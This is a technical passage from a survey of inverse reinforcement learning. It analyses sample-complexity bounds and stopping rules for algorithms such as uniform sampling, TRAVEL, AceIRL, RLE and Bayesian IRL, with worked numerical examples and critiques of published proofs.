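The first term comes from errors in the estimated policy and the second from errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose an action leads to a state of value 4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a state of value 0, and the learner estimates the first probability as 0.6. The second term is then (0.6 − 0.5) × 4 = 0.4. Because the learner overestimates the expected value of the next state by 0.4, it has to lower the immediate reward by 0.4 to explain the same behaviour.

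Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) proved an error-propagation theorem of this kind for discounted tasks in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. Lindner and colleagues adapted it to tasks of H steps. In their version, for every r in the true set there is an r̂ in the estimated set such that, in every state, action and step,

|r_h(s, a) − r̂_h(s, a)| ≤ A_h(s, a) |π_h(a | s) − π̂_h(a | s)| + Σ_s′ V_{h+1}(s′) |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|,

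where π is the expert's policy and π̂ is its estimate. The theorem guarantees one nearby reward for each true reward, not that every pair is close.

The policy term in this version is too small when the expert's policy is stochastic. Suppose the expert takes action a 99% of the time and b 1% of the time at the last step, and b never appears in the data. Every reward in the true set assigns the same value to a and b, because both are optimal. The estimated set also contains a reward that gives 1 to a and 0 to b. The nearest true reward gives 0.5 to each, so the distance is 0.5, but the policy term allows only 0.01. The proof goes wrong where it replaces u and û with probabilities. Metelli and colleagues avoid the problem in their later version by keeping u and û.

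A learner therefore has to see every action the expert ever takes. Zhao and colleagues assume that each of these actions has at least some minimum probability, since otherwise no number of queries would be enough. For example, if the expert takes a second action 1% of the time in each of 25 combinations of state and step, about 620 queries per combination, or about 15,000 in all, give a 95% chance of seeing all 25 rare actions. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state and step, one query for each combination is enough. Zhao and colleagues also consider letting the learner pick an action and ask whether the expert would ever take it, which removes the need to assume a minimum probability.

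The constructed reward can also fall outside the allowed range, in which case it isn't in the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that avoids this. If r lies between −1 and 1 and differs from r̂ by at most ρ, dividing r̂ by 1 + ρ brings it back into the range. The expert's estimated policy remains optimal because only the scale has changed. The distance from r is then at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), and their bound has this form. It applies in both directions, from the true set to the estimated set and back.

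### The uniform-sampling rule

The simplest way to use an error-propagation theorem is to query every combination of state, action and step equally often until the remaining reward error is small everywhere. Lindner and colleagues measure that error by a confidence width. For S states, A actions, rewards from 0 to R_max, and n queries of a given combination, the width is

C_h(s, a) = (H − h) R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), where ℓ = ln(24SAHn²/δ).

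Here h runs from 0 to H − 1. The factor (H − h)R_max is the most that V or A can contribute, and the square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In the main text, the learner stops when

H × (largest C over all states, actions and steps) ≤ ε.

Consider a problem with five states, two actions and five steps, which give 50 combinations of state, action and step. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The largest possible return is 5, so ε allows the learner to lose a tenth of it. The width is largest at step 0, where the rule requires 5 × 5 × 2√(2ℓ/n) ≤ 0.5, or n ≥ 20,000ℓ. Because ℓ depends on n, we solve for n by repeated substitution. This gives n ≈ 740,000 with ℓ ≈ 37, or about 37 million queries across all 50 combinations.

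The proof requires even more queries, because the loss in return can reach 2H times the largest width. So in their appendix, Lindner and colleagues prove the guarantee for a rule that stops at ε/2. That rule takes about 3.2 million queries per combination, or 160 million in total.

Solving the main-text rule for n shows where the 740,000 comes from:

n = 8 H⁴ R_max² ℓ / ε² = 8 × 625 × 1 × 37 / 0.25.

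The largest factor is H⁴. One H² arises because an error in the dynamics at the first step can affect the rewards of all later steps, and the other because the learner might make the largest possible error at every step. The bound is tight only if both worst cases occur together. Doubling the number of steps from five to ten raises the total from 37 million to about 1.4 billion.

The factor ℓ is also larger than it needs to be. About 27 of its 37 units come from the n² inside the logarithm, which corrects for checking the rule repeatedly. This correction is unnecessary because the learner can calculate when it will stop before making any queries. The widths depend only on the number of queries, which uniform sampling makes the same for every combination. With a fixed sample size and no correction, the same argument gives ℓ = ln(8SAH/δ), or about 9, which reduces the total to 9 million queries.

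Uniform sampling takes as many queries on an IRL problem where every action has an obvious outcome as on one full of near-ties. In this respect the rule resembles the fixed design of Even-Dar and colleagues more than LUCB or Track-and-Stop, which stop early when the estimated gap is large.

### What 25 expert actions achieve

Lindner and colleagues aim to satisfy their Definition 2, which requires the recall and precision conditions described earlier. In the example, a learner can satisfy both conditions after 25 expert actions, one for each state and step, even if it has no information about the dynamics.

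This is because the estimated set always contains the reward that gives 1 for each action the learner has seen the expert take and 0 for any other. However wrong the estimated dynamics are, the only way to maximise this reward is to repeat the observed actions. The expert is optimal under every reward in the true set, so repeating the expert's actions is too. The recall condition therefore holds with zero loss for all true rewards at once. The precision condition holds because of the zero reward, as before.

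So the 37 million queries are unnecessary if the learner only has to satisfy Definition 2 or find a good policy in the environment where the expert acted. They can still be worthwhile if the learner must identify the feasible rewards or use a reward in another environment. Even then, most of the queries don't have to involve a person, because a simulator can supply the next states and the expert is needed only to show which actions they take. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* reports sample complexity as a pair of numbers, one for the expert's demonstrations and one for exploring the dynamics.

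### TRAVEL and a known target environment

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues study a learner that will use the reward in a different environment, whose dynamics it already knows. The shortcut with 25 actions doesn't work there because the same actions may have different effects. Lindner and colleagues describe Definition 2 as the stronger requirement because it doesn't assume a known target, but it is much easier to satisfy in this respect.

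According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), the 2021 paper contains two algorithms for a generative model and the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set. One algorithm samples uniformly and needs on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) queries, up to logarithmic factors and with the discount factor γ close to 1. This corresponds to H⁴SA/ε², since 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of H in a discounted task. Lindner and colleagues' bound for uniform sampling is H⁵SA/ε² because they let the reward differ from step to step. If the reward is the same at every step, their bound also falls to H⁴SA/ε².

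The other algorithm, TRAVEL, allocates queries according to their effect in the target environment. A lemma that Lindner and colleagues prove for a single environment helps explain why this can save queries. If an agent follows the best policy for r̂ when the true reward is r, its loss is at most the sum, over all states, actions and steps, of the reward error multiplied by the difference in how often that policy and the best policy for r go there. An error therefore has no effect in a place that both policies visit equally often, or that neither visits. If every good route in the target avoids the lava, the learner can stop querying the lava while its estimate there is still poor.

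Lindner and colleagues compared TRAVEL with uniform sampling in simulation. They had no separate target environment, so they modified TRAVEL to use the estimated environment as its target. For each method, they counted the samples needed to bring regret below 40% of the worst policy's regret, averaged over 50 runs. With its smallest batches, TRAVEL needed 1,560 samples in an environment with four paths, compared with 1,900 for uniform sampling. In an environment with two chains of states, it needed 1,120, compared with 1,980. With batches four times as large, TRAVEL used 4,000 samples in both environments, twice as many as uniform sampling. In three smaller environments from the 2021 paper, TRAVEL needed fewer samples than uniform sampling in one, more in another and about the same number in the third.

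These simulations use the true reward to measure how quickly regret falls. They don't test when either algorithm would have stopped by its own rule.

### A lower bound for the whole feasible set

Metelli and colleagues ask how many queries any algorithm needs to estimate the whole feasible set. They use the Hausdorff distance, so ε is now an error in the reward and not in the return. They prove that for every PAC algorithm there is a problem on which its expected number of queries is at least

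(1/1024) × (H³SA/ε²) × [½ ln(1/δ) + S/5],

provided that δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ and 1/512 replaces 1/1024. The main result assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the whole difficulty lies in the dynamics.

The proof combines two hard problems. The first is close to best-arm identification. In one state, all actions but one lead to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The remaining action, which the learner doesn't know in advance, reaches the good state slightly more often. The expert takes one of the other actions, which can be optimal only if the exceptional action has a lower immediate reward, so the learner has to identify that action. The good and bad states can differ in value by an amount proportional to H, so even a difference in probability of order ε/H matters. Detecting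 it takes on the order of (H²/ε²) ln(1/δ) queries of each action.

In the second problem, an action can lead to many next states. The action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner doesn't know which half is which. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of next states, and each query reveals very little about the pattern, so the learner needs a number of queries proportional to S to identify it. This is where the S inside the brackets comes from.

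Uniform sampling achieves the same rate, with a different width. The algorithm, US-IRL, queries every combination once per round and stops when

The learner stops once 2√2 (H − h + 1) √(2β/n) ≤ ε for every combination, where β = ln(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) ln(e(1 + n/(S − 1))).

In this formula, h runs from 1 to H, and β is a confidence term, not the expert's reliability. Metelli and colleagues prove that US-IRL is PAC and that its sample complexity matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. US-IRL's width also depends only on n, so the algorithm also stops at a time fixed in advance.

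The bounds match in their rate of growth, but their actual values are far apart. With S = 10, A = 2, H = 12, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 500 queries, or roughly two for each combination of state, action and step. By its own formula, US-IRL stops after about 270 million. The theory therefore shows how the number of queries must scale in the worst case, but not whether this small problem needs a thousand queries or a hundred million.

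The lower bound also doesn't show that typical problems are hard. Metelli and colleagues list as an open question which property of an IRL problem could take the place of the gap in a bandit. Without an answer, it's hard to design a stopping rule that finishes early on easy problems and still covers the whole feasible set.

Known features of the state can reduce the dependence on S, but only for the dynamics. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* studies problems where the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. If the learner knows the expert's policy, it needs on the order of H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² exploration episodes, regardless of S. If it doesn't, the number of expert queries must still grow in proportion to S.

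### One reward at a time, or all of them

The lower bound contains a term proportional to S²A, but the upper bound that Lindner and colleagues published a year earlier is proportional to SA. The bounds are compatible because they use different criteria. Definition 2 measures lost return, and in the example the learner could satisfy it with 25 expert actions. The Hausdorff distance requires an accurate counterpart for every feasible reward, including rewards no user would choose.

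The earlier proof also has a gap. It bounds the error in the expected value of the next state by applying Hoeffding's inequality to one value function V at a time, so it only shows that, for each V, the error is small with probability 95%. Definition 2 requires that, with probability 95%, the error is small for every reward at once. This is much stronger because different rewards have different value functions.

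Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with probability 0.01, and the learner samples it 10,000 times. Let V be 1 in half of the states and 0 in the rest. If V is fixed before the sampling, the error in its estimated average is typically about 0.004. Now let V depend on the data, with a value of 1 exactly where the estimated probability is too high. The errors no longer cancel, and the total is about 0.04. Bringing it down to 0.004 takes 100 times as many samples, so the extra factor equals the number of states. (The proof also applies Hoeffding's inequality to a sum of absolute errors, although the inequality covers only the absolute value of the sum. For a single V, moving the absolute value outside the sum repairs this.)

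The weaker order is enough for a guarantee about the expert's real reward, because that reward doesn't depend on the learner's samples and a bound for one fixed V covers it. If a user instead picks a reward from the estimated set, a guarantee about it needs the stronger order, because the choice is made after seeing the data and the reward's V may be one for which the errors add up.

Two later papers deal with the discrepancy differently. Metelli and colleagues keep the earlier rates because they regard them as rates for an easier problem. They explain that the Hausdorff distance requires them to consider the worst V, and therefore to estimate the whole distribution of next states. Zhao and colleagues in effect correct the rate, although they don't call it a correction. In a footnote on AceIRL, the exploring algorithm from the 2022 paper, they replace SA with S²A to account for all value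 functions at once, and add a term for the expert's rare actions.

| Result | Error measured in | Rewards covered | Main term in the number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, as published | Return | One at a time in the proof, all in the definition | H⁵SA/ε² |
| The same result as Zhao and colleagues restate it | Return | All at once | H⁵S²A/ε² |
| Metelli and colleagues | Reward | All at once | H³S²A/ε² |

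The second row converts episodes of H steps into single samples, and the third applies when δ isn't extremely small. The last two rows agree once the errors are in the same units. An error of e in the reward can lower the return by up to 2eH, so a loss of at most ε requires e = ε/(2H). Substituting this for ε in the third row multiplies it by 4H², which gives the H⁵S²A/ε² of the second row, up to a constant.

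*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* finds the same difference for reward compatibility, the score that measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under a given reward. A learner that explores needs on the order of H³SA ln(1/δ)/ε² episodes to score a few rewards fixed in advance, and H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε² to score every possible reward. The paper proves matching lower bounds for both cases, so the extra S is unavoidable unless the user has a short list of candidate rewards in advance.

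### Faster rates when the expert makes mistakes

All of these bounds have ε² in the denominator, so a tenfold smaller error takes a hundred times as many samples. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a better rate, using an argument from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 work on fast rates for IRL. After n rounds of demonstrations, the error in return falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

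A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 and two actions shows how this is possible. Suppose the agent also chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using its estimate D̂ of the gap D. Measure its loss with a bonus for randomness added to the return, so that the expert's own policy is optimal. For small errors, the loss is about

½ p(1 − p)(D̂ − D)²,

where p is the probability that the expert picks the better action. After n queries, the squared error in D̂ averages about 1/(p(1 − p)n), so the average loss is about 1/(2n) whatever the gap. An average loss of 0.01 takes about 50 queries and a loss of 0.001 about 500. The estimate of D itself still improves only as 1/√n. The loss falls faster because the expert's policy is at the top of a smooth curve, where a small error in the reward has very little effect.

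*Inferring Transferable Rewards* extends this to whole trajectories and to rewards that must work under several dynamics. It assumes that the learner knows all these dynamics and the expert's degree of randomness, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The lower bound of Metelli and colleagues doesn't apply, because it concerns reward error under unknown dynamics.

The proof uses localisation, meaning that the learner first collects enough data to be sure its estimate is near the true reward, where the curve is almost quadratic. From then on, a confidence region contains the true weights at every round up to n with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss under each of the available dynamics is at most the size of this region times a measure of how much the learner could still learn from those dynamics. A learner could in principle stop when this product falls below ε for all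 the available dynamics. The published algorithm doesn't do this, and the learner would have to estimate the product because it depends on the expert's true reward.

The first phase can be very long because the information it must collect grows with the fourth power of H. Even if each trajectory is as informative as possible, the condition requires at least 470,000 of them for a problem with five steps, deterministic dynamics, three unknown weights, features of length at most 1, an expert with β = 1, and δ = 0.05. The paper describes its bound on this phase as conservative, and in its simulations the method performed well after a much shorter first phase, but the guarantee doesn't cover those shorter runs. The required length also depends on the unknown reward. The learner can compute a bound that doesn't depend on the reward, but that bound is even looser.

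## Stopping rules when the learner must explore to reach a state

A generative model lets the learner query any state directly. Without one, the learner must reach a state before it can query the expert there, and it must plan its route using dynamics that it is still estimating. This may take a few steps for a nearby state but thousands of episodes for a remote one.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) uses a test environment, the Double Chain, in which the way an agent chooses actions greatly affects how often it reaches distant states. The environment is a row of 31 states. The agent starts in the middle and chooses left or right at each of 20 steps, but moves in the opposite direction 10% of the time. An agent that always chooses right reaches the right-hand end, 15 steps away, in about 71% of episodes, while one that chooses at random gets there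 about once in 2,500 episodes.

### Exploring before the reward is known

An IRL learner has to explore without seeing any rewards. A similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning is reward-free exploration, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020. The learner explores, stops, and only then receives a reward function to plan with. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policies planned from the collected data must be within ε of the optimal value for all reward functions at once.

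Jin and colleagues' method takes each combination of state and step in turn and practises getting there, by treating arrival as a reward of 1. It then collects its data with a random mix of the policies it has practised, for a number of episodes fixed in advance. Kaufmann and colleagues replace this with an adaptive algorithm, RF-UCRL, a variant of a method that Fiechter published in 1994. It keeps an upper bound on how wrong its value estimates could be. With no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

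E_h(s, a) = min { H − h, (H − h) √(2β/n) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) },

where n is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at step h, and β = ln(2SAH/δ) + (S − 1) ln(e(1 + n/(S − 1))). The learner computes the bound backwards from E_{H+1} = 0. The square-root term covers the error in the estimated dynamics at the current step, and the sum adds the largest error that could follow, weighted by how likely each next state seems to be.

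The agent uses the bound E both to choose actions and to decide when to stop. In each state, it takes the action with the largest E, which leads it towards the parts of the environment where its estimates are least certain. It stops when the largest E in the starting state is at most ε/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated return of every policy is then within ε/2 of its true return, for every reward. The policy with the highest estimated return is therefore within ε of optimal, because its estimate and the optimal policy's estimate can each be off by at most ε/2.

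Unlike uniform sampling, this rule can stop at different times in different environments, because E depends on the estimated dynamics and on where the agent has been. But it can't stop sooner when the reward is easy, because it must cover every possible reward.

Kaufmann and colleagues prove that RF-UCRL needs on the order of (SAH⁴/ε²) × (S + ln(1/δ)) episodes. The constants are large, so their bound is about 1.9 billion episodes for the earlier problem with five states, two actions, five steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ménard and colleagues later removed a factor of H from the rate by using an exploration bonus that shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. If the user will choose from only N known rewards, another algorithm replaces the factor S with log N.

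The experiments in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* measure stopping times. On the Double Chain, Kaufmann and colleagues ran RF-UCRL 48 times for up to 100 million transitions and recorded when it would have stopped for various values of ε. They did the same for BPI-UCRL, which sees the rewards while it explores, with runs of up to one million transitions. BPI-UCRL stops when its upper and lower bounds on the best possible return are within ε of each other, much as LUCB does for arms. It stopped far sooner than RF-UCRL because it could ignore the half of the chain without a reward.

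An active IRL learner falls between these two algorithms. It never sees a reward, but the expert's advice shows it which directions are worth taking.

### AceIRL with greedy exploration

Lindner and colleagues adapt reward-free exploration to IRL in an algorithm called AceIRL (Active exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning). The agent chooses how to explore and receives the expert's advice as it does so.

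The simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, uses nearly the same recursion. Because the reward is uncertain as well as the dynamics, the width C from the uniform-sampling rule takes the place of the square-root term:

E_h(s, a) = min { (H − h) R_max, C_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′ | s, a) max_b E_{h+1}(s′, b) }.

Steps now run from 0 to H − 1, and E_H = 0. The agent again takes the action with the largest E, and it stops when

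4 × max_a E_0(s₀, a) ≤ ε,

where s₀ is the starting state. The factor is 4 instead of 2 because the proof has to switch between the real and estimated dynamics twice, and between the true and estimated reward twice. Each switch can cost up to E.

The recursion fixes a problem with stopping rules based on the largest reward error in any state. Consider a two-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The agent first chooses between two actions, each of which leads to a ditch with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise to a road. Uniform sampling stops only when the width in the ditch is at most 0.25, which takes about 3,200 samples of each action there. An agent that can collect those samples only by falling into the ditch would need more than 60 million episodes. In the recursion, the ditch adds at most 0.0001 to the bound at the initial state, however little the agent knows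 about it. AceIRL Greedy would stop after about 300,000 episodes, having visited the ditch about 30 times.

The drawback is that the guarantee covers only the starting state. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues required the error to be small in every state, for every action and at every step. A rule that monitors the starting state can't ensure this, as the ditch example shows. The current version requires a small error only in the starting state. In its acknowledgements, Lindner and colleagues thank a reader for finding a mistake in an earlier version, but they don't specify the mistake.

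Lindner and colleagues prove that AceIRL Greedy needs on the order of H⁵R_max²SA/ε² samples, the same as uniform sampling with a generative model. By this bound, having to explore to reach a state increases the worst-case number of samples by at most constant and logarithmic factors. But the proof has the gap described in the previous section, since it bounds the error for one reward at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues' β includes an (S − 1) term to cover all rewards at once, and AceIRL's widths have no such term.

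### Planning for what exploration will reveal

AceIRL Greedy has two weaknesses that the full version of AceIRL addresses. It explores where uncertainty is high when it makes its plan, even if it updates that plan only once every N_E episodes and will have enough data from there long before the next update. It also explores to reduce uncertainty about all policies, including those the expert's advice has already shown to be bad.

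The learner predicts how much each possible exploration policy would reduce its uncertainty. It uses the estimated dynamics to calculate how often a policy would visit each state and action in the next N_E episodes, adds those expected visits to the visit counts n, and recomputes the confidence interval widths. For example, 3,000 more visits would halve the width for an action with 1,000 visits but narrow it by only 1.5% for an action with 100,000 visits. A greedy learner might still prefer the second action if it leads to larger values.

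The learner maintains a set of plausibly optimal policies. After each update, an IRL method of the user's choice selects a reward r̂ from the estimated feasible set. A policy stays in the set of plausibly optimal policies if its return under r̂ and the estimated dynamics is within 10ε_k of the best, where ε_k is the learner's current error estimate. This set contains every policy at first and shrinks as ε_k falls.

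The learner then chooses the exploration policy that minimises the largest predicted error over the plausible policies. This requires minimising over one set of policies and maximising over another, but Lindner and colleagues make the problem convex by working with visit frequencies instead of policies. Standard software can solve it, but must do so again at every update. The stopping rule has the same form as before, except that the maximum in the recursion is restricted to plausible policies.

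This restriction is safe only if the set keeps the policies that matter. The proof that it does relies on the claim that every true reward is close to every estimated one, which was already shown to fail. For example, every policy is optimal under the zero reward, yet the set excludes any policy that does badly enough under r̂. The expert's policy should stay in the set once the learner has correctly identified the expert's actions, because r̂ then makes that policy optimal in the estimated environment. The faulty claim may therefore do little harm to a user who only wants a good policy there.

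The prediction step is also useful outside IRL. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues apply it to reward-free exploration on the Double Chain, where it clearly outperforms RF-UCRL when the learner has to explore in large batches.

### What Theorem 8 promises

The main theoretical result, Theorem 8, bounds the number of samples that full AceIRL needs by the smaller of two terms, up to constants and logarithms:

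min { H⁵R_max²SA / ε², H⁴R_max²SA ε_last² / (ε² × min A²) }.

The first term is the worst-case bound for AceIRL Greedy. In the second term, ε_last is the learner's error estimate at the last update before it stopped. A is the return lost by taking a non-optimal action once, under the feasible reward closest to the one the learner outputs. The minimum is over all states, actions and steps.

The second term is meant to serve the same role as gaps in bandits. If the learner updates its plan often, ε_last should be only slightly above the level at which it stops, so the ratio ε_last/ε is roughly constant. The term then reduces to a multiple of H⁴R_max²SA / min A², which doesn't depend on ε. A problem where every wrong action substantially reduces the return would therefore need a fixed number of samples, however small the target error.

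However, the minimum includes the actions the expert takes, and for those A is zero. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the minimum is zero in every problem and the second term is infinite. The appendix does not rule these actions out. Its proof shows that the algorithm stops once

C_h(s, a) ≤ A_h(s, a) × ε / (48 ε_{k−1})

for all states, actions and steps, where ε_{k−1} is the previous error estimate. For an optimal action this requires C to be zero, which no finite number of samples achieves. As printed, Theorem 8 therefore gives nothing beyond its first term.

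Taking the minimum over the other actions wouldn't repair the proof, because nothing would then limit the widths of optimal actions. The error estimate includes those widths when it adds up the widths along whole trajectories.

The stopping rule itself also prevents a bound that is independent of ε. The estimate for each first action is at least as large as the width C of that action, so the rule can't be satisfied until

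n ≥ 128 H²R_max²ℓ / ε²

for every first action, where ℓ is the logarithmic factor in C. This holds even if one of them is obviously terrible and the expert has never recommended it. LUCB would stop pulling such an arm early, but AceIRL's rule can't stop until the agent has tried it as thoroughly as the others. A rule that adapts to gaps would have to treat actions differently once the learner knows they are bad.

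### The simulations

Lindner and colleagues tested AceIRL in simulation with an expert who always takes the same action in a given state and step. They inferred the reward with maximum entropy IRL, a standard method. They introduced an environment, Four Paths, with a centre and four arms of ten states each. One of the four ends, chosen at random, has a reward of 1, and all other states have a reward of 0. Each of the four actions has its own probability, up to 30%, of failing and moving the agent in the opposite direction. Episodes last 20 steps.

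As in the comparison with TRAVEL, the table shows how many samples each method needed to bring regret below 40% of the worst policy's regret, averaged over 50 random seeds. A sample is one step in the environment, and the number in brackets is N_E, the number of episodes per update.

| Environment | Full AceIRL | AceIRL Greedy | Random exploration | Uniform sampling with a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
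| Four Paths (50) | 10,780 | 24,180 | 17,840 | 1,900 |
| Four Paths (200) | 16,160 | 52,000 | 17,840 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain (50) | 11,580 | 16,240 | 23,640 | 1,980 |
| Double Chain (200) | 20,400 | 37,200 | 23,640 | 1,980 |
| Chain (1) | 142 | 153 | 161 | 78 |
| Random MDPs (1) | 21 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Gridworld (1) | 48 | 46 | 45 | 43 |

On Four Paths with 50 episodes per update, full AceIRL needed 40% fewer samples than random exploration, a difference of about three standard errors. The greedy version did worse than random exploration. Since it doesn't account for what it will learn during a batch, it can spend all 50 episodes on the same path. With 200 episodes per update, the greedy version needed three times as many samples as random exploration, and the full version's advantage was within the margin of error.

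In both of the larger environments, the learner needed many more samples when it had to explore to reach states. With 50 episodes per update, full AceIRL needed nearly six times as many samples as uniform sampling with a generative model, which can sample any state directly. The worst-case bounds for the two methods don't show this difference because they are of the same order.

The methods perform almost equally well on the Random MDPs and the gridworld. The Random MDPs have nine states, and any action can lead to any state because the transition probabilities are random numbers. Exploration is therefore easy, and every method met the threshold after about two episodes of ten steps. The gridworld has only nine squares and took about five episodes. On the six-state Chain, AceIRL has a small advantage over random exploration.

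The Double Chain results also suggest how much the expert's advice helps. An agent acting at random needs about 2,500 episodes on average to reach the rewarded end once, but a learner exploring at random met the threshold after about 1,180. In many runs, the learner must have found a good enough policy before it reached the goal, presumably because the expert kept recommending "right" along the way.

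None of this tests the stopping rule either, because a learner can't compute its own regret without the true reward.

The published formula shows that the rule would have stopped far later than the point where the learner met the threshold. On Four Paths, 10,780 samples are 539 episodes, so the agent has tried at least one of the four first actions no more than 134 times. The width of that action is still at its cap, whatever δ is. The learner's error estimate is therefore 20, the largest value it can take, and the rule would stop only if ε were 80 or more. (Exploration can still make progress at this stage because the optimisation problem leaves out the cap.)

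No policy can return more than 10 on Four Paths, because the agent needs at least ten steps to reach the goal. A regret of 40% is therefore at most 4. A user who set ε = 4 and δ = 0.05 would have to wait until the agent had tried each first action about 120,000 times. That is 480,000 episodes, or 9.6 million samples, roughly 900 times as many as the learner needed to meet the threshold. This is a minimum, since it ignores the widths at the other 19 steps.

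Most of those samples are used to estimate the dynamics. If the expert were known to be deterministic, the learner would need only 820 recommendations on Four Paths, one for each state-step pair.

### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Zhao and colleagues study the same setting with their stricter measure of error, which compares a policy's values under matched rewards, which are built from the same V and A. They average the difference over the states the policy visits, so hard-to-reach states contribute little, as in AceIRL's recursion. The guarantee must hold for every policy and every matched pair of rewards.

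RLE (Reward Learning with Exploration) has two phases. In the first, the learner explores without a reward until it has a mix of policies that reaches every part of the environment about as often as is feasible. In the second, it follows that mix for K episodes and records the expert's advice. It then estimates the rewards and subtracts a penalty from each estimate, with larger penalties where it has less data. With high probability, no penalized estimate exceeds the true reward, which prevents a planner from choosing an action just because the learner overestimated its reward.

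RLE needs on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes to cover all feasible rewards, and fewer if the user cares only about a small family of them. But the theorem applies only when the target error ε is at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ for five states, two actions and five steps. At larger target errors, the first phase could take most of the time, and the stated rate doesn't account for that phase. RLE also has no adaptive stopping rule, so the user sets the length of both phases and neither ends early on an easy problem.

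Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, not much harder than standard reinforcement learning, but this depends on which reinforcement learning problem one compares it with. RLE's rate matches RF-UCRL's, so exploring for IRL seems to be about as hard as exploring for every reward a user might supply. When ε is small, finding a good policy for one reward takes a number of episodes proportional to SA rather than S²A. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for IRL is H³SA × min(S, A)/ε², which leaves the exact dependence on S open when there are more states than actions. On a grid with 36 squares and four actions, RLE's rate and this lower bound differ by a factor of nine, besides a factor of H and logarithms.

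Zhao and colleagues also show when exploration is unnecessary. If the learner only watches the expert, on the order of H³S²/ε² trajectories are enough to estimate the rewards accurately along the expert's own routes. Because the expert is optimal under every feasible reward and the estimates are never too high, planning with any of these estimates in the same environment loses at most about ε. The learner needs to know about other routes only if it will use the reward in a different environment, and Zhao and colleagues extend both methods to new environments that are similar enough to the original.

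*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* uses reward compatibility instead, so it doesn't have to match rewards. The table compares the main terms, assuming rewards are no larger than 1 and δ is not extremely small.

| Result | What the guarantee limits | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RF-UCRL | Lost return under any reward the user supplies | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| AceIRL, as published | Lost return from the starting state, for feasible rewards | H⁴SA/ε² |
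| AceIRL, as Zhao and colleagues restate it | The same | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| RLE | Error in the value of every policy, for matched rewards | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| Watching the expert | Error in the value of the expert's policy, for matched rewards | H³S²/ε² |
| Reward compatibility | Error in the score of every possible reward | H³S²A/ε² |

The smaller power of H in the last row doesn't make that method better than RLE, because an accurate score doesn't guarantee a good policy, as the muffin example showed.

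*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids exploration because its learner already knows the dynamics it chooses from. After 100 expert trajectories, the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.029 when the learner chose among a uniformly diverse set of training environments and 0.182 when all demonstrations came from one environment. With a less evenly varied set, the losses were 0.126 and 0.244, respectively. Because the number of trajectories was fixed, these experiments compare ways of choosing queries but do not test when to stop.

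## Stopping rules based on a posterior over rewards

The rules in the last two sections have to hold for every reward the expert might have, and they require millions of queries even on problems with a handful of states. A learner can stop far sooner, though with a weaker guarantee, if it starts with a probability distribution over rewards and only guards against those that remain plausible after the demonstrations.

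### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. The learner gives every reward R a prior probability P(R). After seeing a set D of demonstrated state–action pairs, it updates by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π P(a | s, R),

where the product runs over the pairs (s, a) in D and each factor is the Boltzmann formula with Q\* computed for R.

For example, an expert at a fork can take a long road that returns 10 or a shortcut across bad ground. The learner doesn't know whether the penalty for crossing the bad ground is mild, medium or severe, which would make the shortcut worth 12, 8 or −20, so it gives each case a prior probability of one third. An expert with β = 0.5 takes the long road with probability 0.27 if the penalty is mild, 0.73 if it is medium, and almost 1 if it is severe. Each time the expert takes the long road, the learner multiplies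 its probability for each case by the corresponding number, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| Penalty | Prior | After 1 demonstration | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 33% | 13% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 33% | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| Severe | 33% | 50% | 62% | 71% |

A learner that takes the long road has a regret of 2 if the penalty is mild and 0 otherwise. After two demonstrations, the probability that its regret is at most 1 is 95.5%. A rule that requires 95% would stop collecting demonstrations here, although the learner still can't tell a medium penalty from a severe one. The long road is best in both cases, so the learner doesn't need to distinguish them.

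Real problems have too many possible rewards to list in a table, so the learner draws samples from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC is a random walk through the possible rewards that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It is slow because the learner has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran the walk for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every 20th, which leaves about 495 samples.

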